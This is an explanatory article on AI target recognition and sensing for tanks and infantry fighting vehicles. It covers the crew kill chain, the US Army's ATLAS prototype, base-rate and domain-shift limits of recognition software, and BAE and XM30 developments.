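# AI on tanks and infantry fighting vehicles: targeting, sensing and the handling of weapons information

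## How a combat vehicle crew finds and engages a target

Artificial intelligence on tanks and infantry fighting vehicles is mostly software that searches images from the vehicle's cameras and thermal sights, labels what it finds and passes the result to the crew or another unit. Some armies are also trying software that operates on-board equipment in response to spoken orders, or that sends out warnings of chemical and nuclear hazards. Each program takes over part of a job that a few people otherwise do by eye, hand and voice.

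### The vehicles and the people in them

A main battle tank is a heavily armoured tracked vehicle with one large gun. Its crew fires the gun at targets they can see, which soldiers call direct fire. Artillery mostly fires indirectly, at a location someone else has reported. The American main battle tank is the M1 Abrams. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's M-1E3 Abrams Tank Modernization Program* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, the tank's purpose is to move under fire and destroy enemy armoured forces, and each armoured brigade has 87 of them.

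An infantry fighting vehicle carries both soldiers and a gun. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set the gun's minimum calibre at 20 millimetres, and this gun distinguishes the vehicle from an armoured personnel carrier. The American M2 Bradley entered service in 1981 with a 25-millimetre cannon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026) describes the Bradley's role as transporting infantry, supporting them with fire after they dismount, and destroying enemy fighting vehicles. According to the trade site Army Technology, it carries a commander, a gunner, a driver and six infantry soldiers.

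An Abrams has a crew of four, and the U.S. Army's *Tank Platoon* (2012) sets out their duties. The commander directs the tank's movement, sends its reports, calls for artillery, swings the gun roughly onto a target and gives the order to fire. The gunner searches through the sights, aims, and fires both the main gun and the machine gun beside it. The driver picks routes with cover and, in a fight, helps to spot targets and see where the rounds land. The loader feeds the gun, looks after the radios, watches the rear and looks out for aircraft and missiles until the shooting starts. The manual advises giving the loader's seat to the second most experienced soldier in the crew, because it is a good position for watching the tank's surroundings and following its digital displays.

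The Army has since issued new editions of this manual, in 2019 and 2025. *Forging the Thunderbolt's Foundation* (Payne, 2025) lists changes in the latest edition concerning drones, electronic warfare, maintenance and large-scale war, but none to where crew members sit.

### One engagement, from search to assessment

The US Army calls the whole process the "direct fire kill chain". Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain* reprints the official description, which defines it as a continuing series of connected tasks that puts the right amount of force on a confirmed threat. Armies divide the series differently, but eight stages cover it well enough: search, detection, recognition, identification, decision, aiming, firing and assessment.

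A tank is waiting at the edge of a wood, and each crew member is searching in a different direction. The gunner notices a warm patch in the thermal sight that doesn't match the hedge around it. This is detection, and he knows only that something is there. When he can make out tracks and a turret, he has recognised it as a tank rather than a truck. To identify it, he has to work out the particular type and, more importantly, which side it belongs to. A sharper picture does not always show which side, because Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a gunner or a program can get the model right and still not know whose it is.

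The commander decides whether to fire. The U.S. Army manual of 2012 requires every tank commander to confirm that a target is hostile before issuing any fire command. It says that lack of positive identification is, in many situations, the primary cause of fratricide, the killing of one's own side by mistake. The order has a fixed format. The U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025), an article by the service's gunnery branch about its new training manual, describes a sample order that the control tower reads to a crew on the range. The sample alerts the crew, describes the targets in order of priority, tells the crew to take the most dangerous first and points to a landmark near them. It then adds a control, which requires the commander to positively identify the threat before giving the word to fire. The branch insists that this is a safety measure and not just "phrases to say".

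The sample order also contains the words "weapons free", which cover any target that nobody has positively identified as *friendly*. A friendly vehicle that the crew fails to recognise would pass this test but fail the commander's, which is presumably why the order includes both. The difference also matters for software, because a label on a screen can obscure whether the system has confirmed that a vehicle is hostile or has merely not recognised it as friendly.

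After that the gunner measures the range, aims and fires. The commander judges whether the shot had the intended effect, and the crew keeps checking until it can report its sector clear. Instead of firing, the commander may report the target and ask for artillery. The crew's report then becomes a fire mission, which is an order for another weapon to strike a stated target.

### Working out the aim, and working out what the thing is

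Tanks have automated the aiming stage for decades with a fire control system, which consists of the sights, rangefinder, computer and drives that aim the weapon. The rangefinder times a laser pulse to the target and back, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result to get the distance. An echo after ten microseconds means the target is 1,500 metres away. A ballistic computer uses that distance, the type of ammunition and conditions such as wind to calculate the angle at which the barrel must point. Gyroscopes and motors then hold the gun steady while the hull pitches over rough ground. The U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* describes a live-fire accuracy test in which the gunner still "lases" the target so that the computer can produce its solution, then refines the aim by hand.

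None of this equipment identifies the target. If the crew lases a haystack, the computer will calculate a valid firing solution for it.

Engineers use machine learning for that missing part. They show a program many labelled images, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Given a new image, the program returns a class, such as tank, truck or person, and a confidence score, which need not equal the chance that the class is right. An error in the range given to a ballistic computer makes the round miss the aim point by a distance that engineers can calculate, whereas a classification error can lead the gunner to aim accurately at the wrong target.

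The French defence company Thales sells a set of crew aids called DigitalCrew. Thales' *Why computing power, as much as platform design, determines armoured vehicle lethality* distinguishes the detection, tracking and image-blending functions from the AI classification that the company wants to add. Those functions use older mathematical methods and run on today's vehicle computers. A program can detect movement, for example, without being trained to recognise tanks. Thales would also like software to weigh several targets by type, range and behaviour and recommend which to engage first, which would give it a role in the commander's decision.

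### Why armies want it

The simplest reason is that the crew has too much to look at. A tank crew sees poorly with the hatches closed, and according to the 2012 manual, foot soldiers can exploit the blind area close to the hull. Cameras improve the view but can produce more video than the crew can watch. Thales says a modern armoured vehicle can have dozens of cameras, while its crew can actively monitor perhaps two feeds. The company has software to sell and cites no trial for the figure of two, but its general point is hard to dispute, since nobody can watch twenty screens while driving.

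Crews are also getting smaller. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Army's chief of staff as promising a smaller crew for the M1E3, the next version of the Abrams. Army Recognition, a trade publication, reports plans for an unmanned turret and an automatic loader that could reduce the crew to three. AbramsX, a demonstrator that the tank's manufacturer showed in 2022, also has a crew of three, plus an on-board AI system meant to alert the crew to distant threats and rank targets for fire. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army shows XM30 infantry fighting vehicle designs competing to replace Bradley* reports that those designs have a crew of two, compared with the Bradley's three.

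Because of drones, crews must now search the sky as well. Task & Purpose's *The Army has a novel solution to its drone problem* counts more than 100 mentions of unmanned systems in the 2025 tank manual, which tells platoons to assume that the enemy is observing them. The manual gives every vehicle an "air guard", probably the loader, who is to watch the horizon and also listen, with engines off and headgear removed. The planned three-person crew would make this harder, because an automatic loader handles only the ammunition and leaves the watching and listening to the remaining soldiers or a machine. This is probably the strongest argument for the software, and the Army's own design choices have helped to create the need.

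### Computing inside the hull

A tank should not rely on a distant data centre, so it needs on-board processing, which is computing done inside the vehicle without a link to a remote server. In *The vehicle is the computer* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026), Charlie Niles of Leonardo DRS, a firm that builds vehicle computers, argues that the sensors produce too much data to send away and bring back in time for an instant decision, and that an enemy will try to jam the radio links at the worst moment. The crew still needs the radio to report to other units, but a short text message is far easier to get through than live video from every camera.

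The drawback is that the computer has to fit inside an armoured hull, and every new function needs power, cooling and space, which are all scarce there. The Congressional Research Service describes the Bradley as widely considered to be at the limit of the electronics, armour and defensive systems it can take. The Army wants a hybrid-electric drive in the Bradley's successor partly to power such equipment.

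A computer that is too weak for its program causes delay. Thales gives the example of a vehicle whose hardware was specified in the early 2010s and which is only now entering service. Its graphics processor runs classification at five or six frames a second, but Thales says it needs 30 to 60. At five frames a second, the picture is up to a fifth of a second old before the next one arrives, and in that time a vehicle crossing at 36 kilometres an hour moves two metres. At 30 frames a second, it moves about 33 centimetres. Thales calls the slow display unusable for people and fit only for passing data between machines. Thales wants armies to buy new processors every three to five years, but if its assessment is right, it is worrying, because on old hardware the easiest person to leave out is the one who would have checked the picture.

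### What the machine can do before a person acts

In aided target recognition, the software only advises. It draws a box around a shape and suggests a label, and nothing more happens until the gunner or commander acts. If the same software is connected to the turret drives, it can also swing the gun onto the target and prepare the shot. A human is *in* the loop if the system cannot fire until a person approves, and *on* the loop if it fires unless a person stops it.

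Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems can look identical on the screen. But if the crew does nothing, because the gunner is wounded, is busy with another target, or has not noticed, only the human-on-the-loop system fires.

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which detect incoming rockets and missiles and shoot them down or throw them off course, could hardly work if a person had to approve every shot. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from across a street arrives in less than a second, so the crew's decision is whether to switch the system on. The same crew may well keep full control of the main gun. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much control people have over each function than over the vehicle as a whole.

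Nor does either phrase tell anyone how good the control is. A commander who has two seconds, one label and no view of his own is formally in the loop when he presses the button. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, can reduce his approval to a reflex. (US policy on autonomous weapons avoids both phrases and speaks of human judgment.)

### Target reports, hazard warnings and nuclear decisions

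A vehicle's sensors can trigger things other than gunfire. Soldiers use the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for both hazards and the defence against them. Tank crews train for these hazards, and U.S. Army range scripts include CBRN engagements with instructions on wearing masks. "Weapons of mass destruction" is a narrower term for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, in some definitions, radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. For example, a shell that bursts a chlorine storage tank at a waterworks creates a CBRN hazard even though no weapon of mass destruction was used.

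Information about weapons comes in three kinds, which differ in who acts on it and what happens if it is wrong. A target report identifies an object and its location, such as a tank at a road junction, so that the reader can fire on it. If the label is wrong, the reader may kill friendly troops or civilians. A hazard warning goes to people in danger so that they can put on masks, close hatches or take another road. A missed hazard may kill them, while a false warning wastes their time, makes them uncomfortable and, if repeated often enough, leads them to stop trusting the detector.

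Suppose that acting on a false alert does harm *c*, that ignoring a true one does harm *L*, and that *p* is the probability that the alert is true. Acting is then the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*). If a missed gas attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary masking, crews should mask whenever the probability of an attack is above one per cent. For a shot that might hit one's own troops, *c* is enormous, so the probability must be much higher to justify firing. There is therefore a decent case for letting a machine send out hazard warnings unasked but making it wait before anybody fires. The case weakens if false warnings come so often that crews stop masking.

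An input to a nuclear decision is information that reaches the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, such as a warning that missiles are in flight. It travels through nuclear command, control and communications, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform those decisions and carry the orders. Here *c* and *L* are both catastrophic, and no threshold makes either error tolerable.

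The same reading can become a different kind of information as it moves up the chain of command. For a neighboring platoon, a radiation alarm from a reconnaissance vehicle is a reason to stay away from a valley. If a headquarters forwards the alarm as evidence that the enemy has used a nuclear weapon, it becomes an input to a nuclear decision, even though the detector and its reading haven't changed.

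## ATLAS: the US Army's aided targeting prototype

The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, or ATLAS, is a US Army prototype that searches infrared images for possible targets and shows them to the gunner as a column of small pictures. When the gunner touches a picture, ATLAS turns the gun to that target. The Army started the program in 2019, had about 40 soldiers try it in 2020 and put it on an Abrams in 2022. It is probably the best documented case of software taking over a tank crew's searching and aiming, though the Army has published far more about its purpose than about its performance.

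### A badly worded notice

In February 2019 the Army posted a notice on a federal contracting website inviting companies to Fort Belvoir, Virginia, the following month. According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, the Army wanted a system that could acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than the current manual process. It asked for papers on sensors, image processing, data collection, fire control and installation in vehicles. The second A in ATLAS then stood for "Automated".

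The news site Quartz ran the story under a headline about tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, objected that the words "acquire, identify, and engage targets" came close to the UN's definition of lethal autonomy. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) attributes much of the controversy to military terminology. Soldiers use "lethality" for almost any improvement to a weapon, including a better thermal sight, and "engage" can mean shooting someone or talking with them over tea. The head of the Pentagon's AI centre apparently learned of the program from the notice, and within hours he contacted the Army about the coverage he expected.

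The Army then revised the notice, adding a paragraph that promised to follow the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards, including its directive on autonomous weapons, but it did not change the program. In Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), an Army official said the software's abilities did not put the machine "in a position to kill anybody". Don Reago, an Army engineer quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), compared ATLAS to a very fast second set of eyes. By October 2020 the Army had replaced "Automated" with "Aided" in ATLAS's full name.

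The headline was wrong about the 2019 program, because under the Army's plan that June, ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger. But Russell was worried about the next step, and remarks by Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisition chief, soon gave that concern some support. In Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019), Jette suggested that an officer might one day look at drone images and clear a platoon of robots to fire on a whole group of targets. He described a gun that presents five targets and, after a single approval, fires at all five.

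Jette called this "on the loop". By the stricter definition, the human is still *in* the loop, because the gun fires only at targets that a person has approved. But one button press now covers five decisions, and Jette accepted that the person pressing it might never see the targets directly. Russell replied that the algorithm would then be making both the recognition and the firing decisions. He was right about recognition, at least if the officer has little more than the software's labels to rely on. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, welcomed the project. He argued that only trials could show how often such systems go wrong, and he wanted that data before anyone debated which tasks to give them.

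### Two vehicles and a cable

The Army showed reporters the prototype on 28 October 2020 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. A Griffin, a test vehicle built by General Dynamics, carried an unmanned turret with a 50-millimetre cannon and, on top, a mid-wave infrared camera that turned constantly to scan the range. Long cables connected the Griffin to an M113, an old type of armoured personnel carrier, where the gunner sat with a touchscreen and something like a video-game controller. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, reports that the Army put the gunner in a separate vehicle from the gun for safety, because it planned to fire live ammunition within weeks.

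ATLAS consists of the sensor, the recognition program and the display, and Army officials repeatedly told reporters that it could go on almost any vehicle. The turret's fire control came from a separate project, the Advanced Lethality and Accuracy System for Medium Caliber (ALAS-MC), and the cannon from a third. Breaking Defense (2020), whose reporter tried the controls, points out that the touchscreen would improve on current switches even without AI. This complicates every claim about speed, because part of the gain must come from the screen and the powered turret and would remain if a person did all the searching.

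The reporter also writes that he could have opened fire if the Army had enabled one more button. Firing seems to have used the same controls, with that button disabled for visitors. A disabled button is harder to verify and easier to change than the 2019 safeguard, which was a missing connection that an outsider could check by looking.

### How the software gets from pictures to a label

To build recognition software, engineers film vehicles from many angles and distances, and someone marks each vehicle in the footage and records what it is. *FDCT* (2025), a paper on classifying targets with several sensors at once, describes some of the image collections researchers use. One, DSIAC, has 174,600 frames in mid-wave infrared, the same band as the ATLAS camera, and ten classes of vehicle. Eight are Soviet-designed weapons, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and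 the other two are a pickup and a "sport vehicle". Another has only 461 pairs of infrared images. Its seven classes are a pickup, five American military vehicles and "unknown".

These collections are examples of such data, but the Army may well have used other images for ATLAS. Gathering such images takes work. For a related recognition project, a team from the Army and Carnegie Mellon University spent five days collecting data at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield*. A high frame count can also make a collection seem more varied than it is, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical and even a hundred thousand frames may show only ten vehicles.

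Training adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the human ones. Engineers then test it on labelled pictures they kept out of training.

On the vehicle, the program first marks possible objects in an image, then gives each one a score for every class on its list. Many programs rescale these scores so that they add up to one, and report the highest as the confidence score. An object might get 0.90 for T-72, 0.07 for BMP-2 and 0.03 for all other classes combined. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which an object appears on the gunner's screen. With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer tanks but shows the gunner more rocks and lorries.

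Rescaling makes the scores add up to one even for a vehicle that isn't on the list, so a listed class can still get the top score, and a high one. A program with only the ten DSIAC classes has no label for an Abrams and may well classify it as a T-72. Adding an "unknown" class helps, but the engineers then need pictures of things outside the listed classes. They can also check calibration, which means checking whether about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.90 are right. The result holds only for pictures similar to those used in the check.

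### From the list of targets to the trigger

An Abrams crew today works through an engagement almost entirely by hand. The gunner has to aim, measure the range, choose the cannon or the machine gun, and enter the ammunition type into the ballistic computer. He finds all the switches by touch to keep his eye on the sight. The crew repeats this process for each target.

ATLAS shows still pictures of the proposed targets in a line on the left of the touchscreen, and the main part of the screen shows what the gun is pointing at. When the gunner touches a picture, the turret turns until the object is in the centre of the sight, and the fire control system recommends ammunition and either a single shot or a burst. When the Breaking Defense reporter touched a group of infantry dummies, the system recommended a burst of explosive shells. For a vehicle, it recommended one armour-piercing round. The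 gun does not fire if the gunner does nothing. He can accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, adjust the settings first, or disengage.

| Stage | Abrams crew working by hand | ATLAS prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Commander and gunner move their sights | Sensor and software scan continuously, and the crew can search too |
| Detection and recognition | Crew | Software makes the list, and the gunner looks at the pictures |
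| Identification as hostile | Crew | Crew, according to the Army's project lead |
| Decision | Commander | The person at the touchscreen |
| Aiming | Gunner lays the gun, takes the range and enters the ammunition | Turret and fire control do most of it, and the gunner can adjust |
| Firing | Gunner | Gunner |
| Assessment | Commander and gunner | Crew |

Accounts of ATLAS differ on how far the software identifies targets. Dawne Deaver, who led the project, told C4ISRNET that soldiers always make the final decision on whether a target is a threat. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that the algorithm "makes a decision on whether that is a target or not a target". Kris Osborn reports Murray's remark on the defence site Warrior Maven and adds that such software can tell an allied NATO tank from a Russian one within seconds. It may do this by recognising the type of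 tank, which would work only where the two sides have different tanks.

The software listed a real pickup truck among its targets at Aberdeen. That was correct on a firing range, where someone had parked the truck as a target. On a wartime road, the same label would cover both a militia's gun truck and a farmer's pickup, and the gunner would have to tell which it was from a picture and whatever else he knew.

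The order of events also puts some pressure on the gunner. By the time he looks closely at an object, the gun is pointing at it and the system has proposed a round. Tank gunners already point the gun at things to inspect them, because their main sight moves with it. ATLAS differs in that its software has put the object on a list of targets before the gunner has formed any view of it.

### Soldiers in a simulated turret

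Tank crew members began trying ATLAS in small groups in August 2020, and 44 had done so by the end of October, according to Breaking Defense. Most of them used a simulator. C4ISRNET's *Mixed-reality systems can bring soldier feedback into development earlier than ever before* (2020) describes a seat behind tall blue walls, a virtual-reality headset, a copy of the touchscreen and a 3D-printed controller. The soldiers said the headset made the simulation more realistic than the touchscreen and controller alone.

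The simulator put targets on the screen as ATLAS would, but the staff decided which ones appeared and how good the information was, so they were not testing the recognition program. Christopher May, who helped run the Army's modelling work, said, "We're controlling how the algorithm performs." The staff did this so that they could give a soldier perfect information in one run and worse information in the next, and see how his performance changed.

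It is close to the ideal way to measure automation bias, which contributed to deadly mistakes with Patriot missiles in 2003. If soldiers shoot at a wrong picture nearly as readily as at a right one, they aren't checking. May said the team was collecting quantitative data on this kind of influence, both good and bad. But neither C4ISRNET nor the Army's own later article on the tests gives any scores, so the most valuable result of the trials is not publicly known.

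*Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021) reports one clear finding. When a soldier selected a picture, the sensor's view jumped to the object, and he could then easily lose track of where he had been scanning. A gunner searching a tree line from left to right might look at a suspicious shape on the far right, return to the wrong place and leave part of the line unsearched. The developers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position. Soldiers from the 3rd Infantry Division then used it extensively in another round of tests, but Snyder doesn't report whether it solved the problem.

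Timing single shots would probably have missed this fault, because the shot is faster and the problem appears later, during the search. It emerged from a few conversations with soldiers, which supports the Army's decision to involve them before the design was fixed.

### Three targets in the time of one

The Army's main claim for ATLAS is speed. In the Army video *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) says that it lets a crew handle three targets in the time normally needed for one. The Army had asked for the same threefold improvement in 2019, before the prototype existed. The video's published description includes no measurements, and at the demonstration reporters attended, officials declined to say how much faster ATLAS was than a traditional crew.

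ATLAS could conceivably make a crew three times faster, because searching takes time and the system can add a second and third target to the list while the gunner deals with the first. The gain is probably larger against several targets than against one. But a well-trained crew already completes the manual steps in seconds, and it still needs some of that time if it is to check anything.

In a hypothetical example, a crew needs 12 seconds per target, with eight spent finding it, laying the gun and working the switches, and four spent examining it closely and deciding. If ATLAS reduced the eight seconds to zero, the crew would still need four, making it three times as fast. If ATLAS reduced the eight seconds only to two, the total would be six seconds and the crew would be twice as fast. To be three times as fast in that case, the crew would have to cut its checking from four seconds to two.

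So the same headline figure could come from crews no longer wasting time on switches or no longer looking carefully. To show which, the Army would have to publish the number of wrong shots along with the times, and say how experienced the crews were and whether the targets were hidden or in plain view. Jette argued in 2019 that the automated system might make fewer mistakes than soldiers under extreme stress, but nobody seems to have published a comparison that would show whether it does.

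### How many alerts are right

The accuracy figure in circulation comes from General Murray, who, in Osborn's account, said aided target recognition could identify images of threats as much as 98 per cent of the time. Murray, a former Bradley gunner, recalled that soldiers who could identify close to 70 per cent of the threats on a set of flashcards often became gunners.

The two figures aren't comparable. The 70 per cent was a rough threshold for choosing gunners, who presumably improved with training. The 98 per cent is a maximum ("as much as"), and Murray was speaking of the technology in general and named no test that produced it. Every flashcard also shows a vehicle, whereas most of what a tank's camera captures is not a target.

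That last difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks. It detects 95 per cent of the tanks and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other objects. On average, it will produce 9.5 true alerts (95 per cent of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2 per cent of 990). Only about 32 per cent of the alerts are therefore right, even though both starting rates sound good.

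The share of alerts that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of objects that are tanks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise this share only from 32 to 34 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 83. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were tanks instead of 10, about 84 per cent of alerts would be right with the same software. The program's alerts can therefore be much less reliable beside a road full of refugees' cars than in a battle between armoured brigades.

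The software in the example also classifies 98 per cent of the objects correctly, counting the 9.5 tanks it finds and the 970.2 other objects it does not flag. This figure is accurate but misleading, because software that never raised an alert would score 99 per cent without finding any tanks.

Such a list is still useful. The gunner has about 29 pictures to look at instead of 1,000 objects, and nearly all the tanks are among them. A one-in-three chance that a picture shows a tank justifies a second look but not a shot. The gunner still has to check each false alert, and in the version that soldiers first tried, doing so may also have made him lose his place in the scan. The crew must also keep searching for tanks themselves, because the list will sometimes leave one out.

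### Terrain, weather and vehicles that were not in the training images

Engineers measure rates like the 95 and 2 per cent in the example on a particular set of images, and the rates can change with a different set. Infrared images are especially changeable because they depend on temperature. A truck looks different after a night in the rain than after an afternoon in the sun, and so do the road and the trees behind it.

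Training makes this worse because it reinforces the use of anything that separates the classes in the training images, whether or not it has to do with the vehicles. If most of the tanks in a collection stand on sand and most of the trucks on asphalt, the program can score well partly by telling sand from asphalt. It will also score well on the pictures the engineers held back for testing if those come from the same days of filming, so the weakness appears only in images taken somewhere else.

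Researchers call such a change "domain shift", and recent papers on infrared detection treat it as a central problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a study of spotting vehicles from drones, finds substantial shifts between and within public image collections, caused by differences in place, weather, time of day, viewpoint and sensor. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that detectors are particularly susceptible to changes in the sensor, the surroundings and the targets. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) states that the shifts "often cause severe performance degradation".

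These papers deal with drones and with small, distant targets, and none tested ATLAS, so they don't show how much worse it would do in a new country. But the cause they describe does apply to ATLAS. If unfamiliar terrain lowered detection to 80 per cent and raised false alarms to 5 per cent in the earlier example, there would be 8 true alerts and 49.5 false ones, so only about one alert in seven would be right.

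There are two main remedies. One is to adapt the program with images from the new setting, but an army may not get many pictures of a battlefield before it arrives. The other is to train the program on images so varied that it has to rely on the vehicles themselves. The second suits an army better, but its engineers must test the program in places they did not train it for to confirm that it has worked.

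Laboratory tests with soldiers cannot show how well the software performs in changing field conditions. John Graybeal, the psychologist who ran the Army's perception tests, told Snyder that he valued them because every soldier sees the same picture, whereas in the field a passing cloud can change the task from one soldier to the next. That consistency is sound practice for measuring people, but tests of the software need to include changes such as passing clouds.

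### On an Abrams, and afterwards

In November 2022, the Army tested ATLAS in rougher conditions, mounting it on an Abrams during the five-week Project Convergence exercise in California. Soldiers used it in mock battles against other soldiers. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* examined the official photographs, which show the laser equipment that scores hits in such exercises and a boxy sensor on a rotating base behind the main gun. The tank also had what looked like an air-conditioning unit at the back of the turret, probably for the computers.

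The Army released only a caption about the outcome. Mozeyko (2023), in *Project Convergence 2022*, writes that ATLAS demonstrated "a wide range of aided target acquisition, tracking and reporting capabilities" in a realistic combat environment, but gives no detection rate, false-alarm count or engagement time. An exercise of this kind could have measured all three, including in bad weather and with friendly vehicles present, and the Army may have the results on file.

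It is just as unclear what happened with the live-fire test. The Army first scheduled it for June 2020, but in October it was still about a month away. Richard Nabors, a scientist on the project, said then that the Army might decide what to do next "very shortly" after the test. Neither Snyder's 2021 article nor the 2023 caption mentions a live-fire test or a decision.

The Army seems never to have announced that it would buy ATLAS or that it had cancelled it. In August 2025 Mathew Wilson, who leads Army work on recognition software for small drones, said that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded" when explaining why soldiers had been so pleased with a drone that found targets for them (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*). ATLAS was therefore not regular equipment on any tank more than six years after the notice.

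Parts of the work continued under other names. HigherGov's *Technology Maturation Initiatives*, a summary of the Army's budget request for 2025, does not mention ATLAS, but it says the ALAS-MC project was still developing target-detection algorithms and automated turrets for future combat vehicles. The Army also plans to give the Abrams a sharper infrared sight, the model once intended as an upgrade for the ATLAS camera. The U.S. Army's *Supporting maneuver through acquisition* mentions machine learning as a way to process the sight's images. Edwards (2025) reports in *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* that by late 2025 the Army was trying other recognition tools in its Ivy Sting exercises. BAE Systems was then preparing to show its own software on Bradleys, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

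## Target and drone recognition on the Bradley, AMPV and XM30

BAE Systems, which builds the Bradley, has developed its own recognition software. In December 2025 it announced plans to show the software on the Bradley and on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV), a tracked carrier that is replacing the old M113. Like ATLAS, the software finds objects in camera images and proposes labels for them. The Army is testing two designs for the Bradley's successor, the XM30, which is due to get sensors that find drones and has a crew of two instead of the Bradley's three. Recognition software on the XM30 would therefore have to make up for the missing crew member as well as help the other two.

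### BAE's software and the view from the ground

According to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), BAE planned to debut AI target-recognition software on both vehicles in January 2026. Bradleys would carry it at an Army III Corps event at Fort Hood, Texas, and AMPVs in an exercise under Transformation in Contact, an Army effort to try out new equipment in ordinary units. The Army had no contract for the software.

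Don Widener, a chief technology officer at BAE, told Breaking Defense that in tests comparing soldiers with and without such software, the team of human and machine "always wins". He gave no scores and did not explain what counted as winning.

Widener's point about the angle of view is more persuasive. He said the Army and Air Force had spent the past decade concentrating on images taken from above by drones and satellites. These usually show a vehicle's whole outline against a road or a field. A camera on a Bradley captures the front or side, often with the lower half behind a hedge. Apparent size also varies more within one picture, since a truck at 100 metres looks thirty times as long as it would at three kilometres. For a model trained on overhead images, this is an extreme case of domain shift, so engineers have to retrain it.

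BAE gets many of the new pictures from its own simulation engine, Virtual Battlespace 4. The simulator places every vehicle in the scene, so each image comes with an exact label and nobody has to mark it by hand. Engineers can also generate as many images as they like of the same tank at dusk, in rain or behind a wall. But simulated heat, dust and foliage only approximate what a real sensor records, so a model may rely on quirks of the simulator, just as it might rely on sand or asphalt in the background of real footage.

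The test images matter a great deal, and BAE makes the vehicle, the simulator and the model. Under US government guidance, agencies running independent evaluations are supposed to use test data that the vendor can't access, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. For BAE's software, that would mean real images from Army sensors, preferably from places the company has never filmed or modelled.

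Neither BAE nor the Army appears to have published results from the two showings or confirmed that they took place. The Department of War's *Condor Rebirth Protects Armored Units on the Modern Battlefield* (2026) describes a later exercise at Fort Hood. Over five days in March, the 1st Cavalry Division, part of III Corps, used Bradleys, infantry and scattered sensors to send data to AI-supported command posts. The report describes the test as a success, but it covers data sharing between units and does not mention BAE's software. In the same week, BAE Systems (2026) announced a partnership with the data company Scale AI and named its Aided Target Recognition as a product that speeds up decisions, but gave no figures.

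The Army's own recognition software is further along, but for use on drones. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that an Army research centre adapted it with help from an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. The Army trains these models on images of relevant targets in a range of environments, which should make them less dependent on any one landscape. That work is of little use to a Bradley, whose cameras are about three metres off the ground. The only public evidence for ground vehicles is still BAE's description of its product.

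### The XM30 and its two seats

Both XM30 designs seat the commander and driver side by side in the hull, below an unmanned turret with a 50-millimetre cannon. The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers* reports that cameras give the crew and the infantry in the back an all-round view. Neither design has a gunner's station, so the commander presumably does most of the searching and aiming that a Bradley's gunner does.

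General Dynamics Land Systems sent its first prototype, the Wolf, to Aberdeen Proving Ground on 21 August 2026. Its competitor, American Rheinmetall, announced on 1 September that it had delivered its first Lynx (Sampson, 2026, *American Rheinmetall delivers its first prototype to replace Bradley Fighting Vehicle*). Each company must deliver eight vehicles to the Army.

The plan for testing the XM30 prototypes has changed. In April, Axios' *1st Cavalry gets new armor* reported that two platoons would take XM30s to the National Training Center in California around March 2027. By October, the companies were instead sending seven vehicles each to a 1st Cavalry brigade at Fort Hood, for trials that could finish in February or March. Military Times' *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (2026) reported that soldiers already had a Lynx and could at least climb in and turn it on. General Dynamics expected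 soldiers to be allowed to operate its Wolf from late November or December. They would then fight mock battles and move on to live firing, where they can judge the fire control system, the company's strategy director told Defense Daily (*GD To Deliver All XM30 Prototypes By Late November*).

He also expects the Army to choose a winner in spring 2027, earlier than its previous target of late 2027. The Army has not announced that date, and General Troy Denomy, who is in charge of buying such vehicles, has said it may choose neither design if testing produces no clear winner.

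Published descriptions of the prototypes focus on engines, guns and cameras, and it is unclear whether either prototype has its recognition software yet. If they do, staying in Texas has a drawback, because the soldiers will see the software work in only one landscape. The earlier plan would have added a desert.

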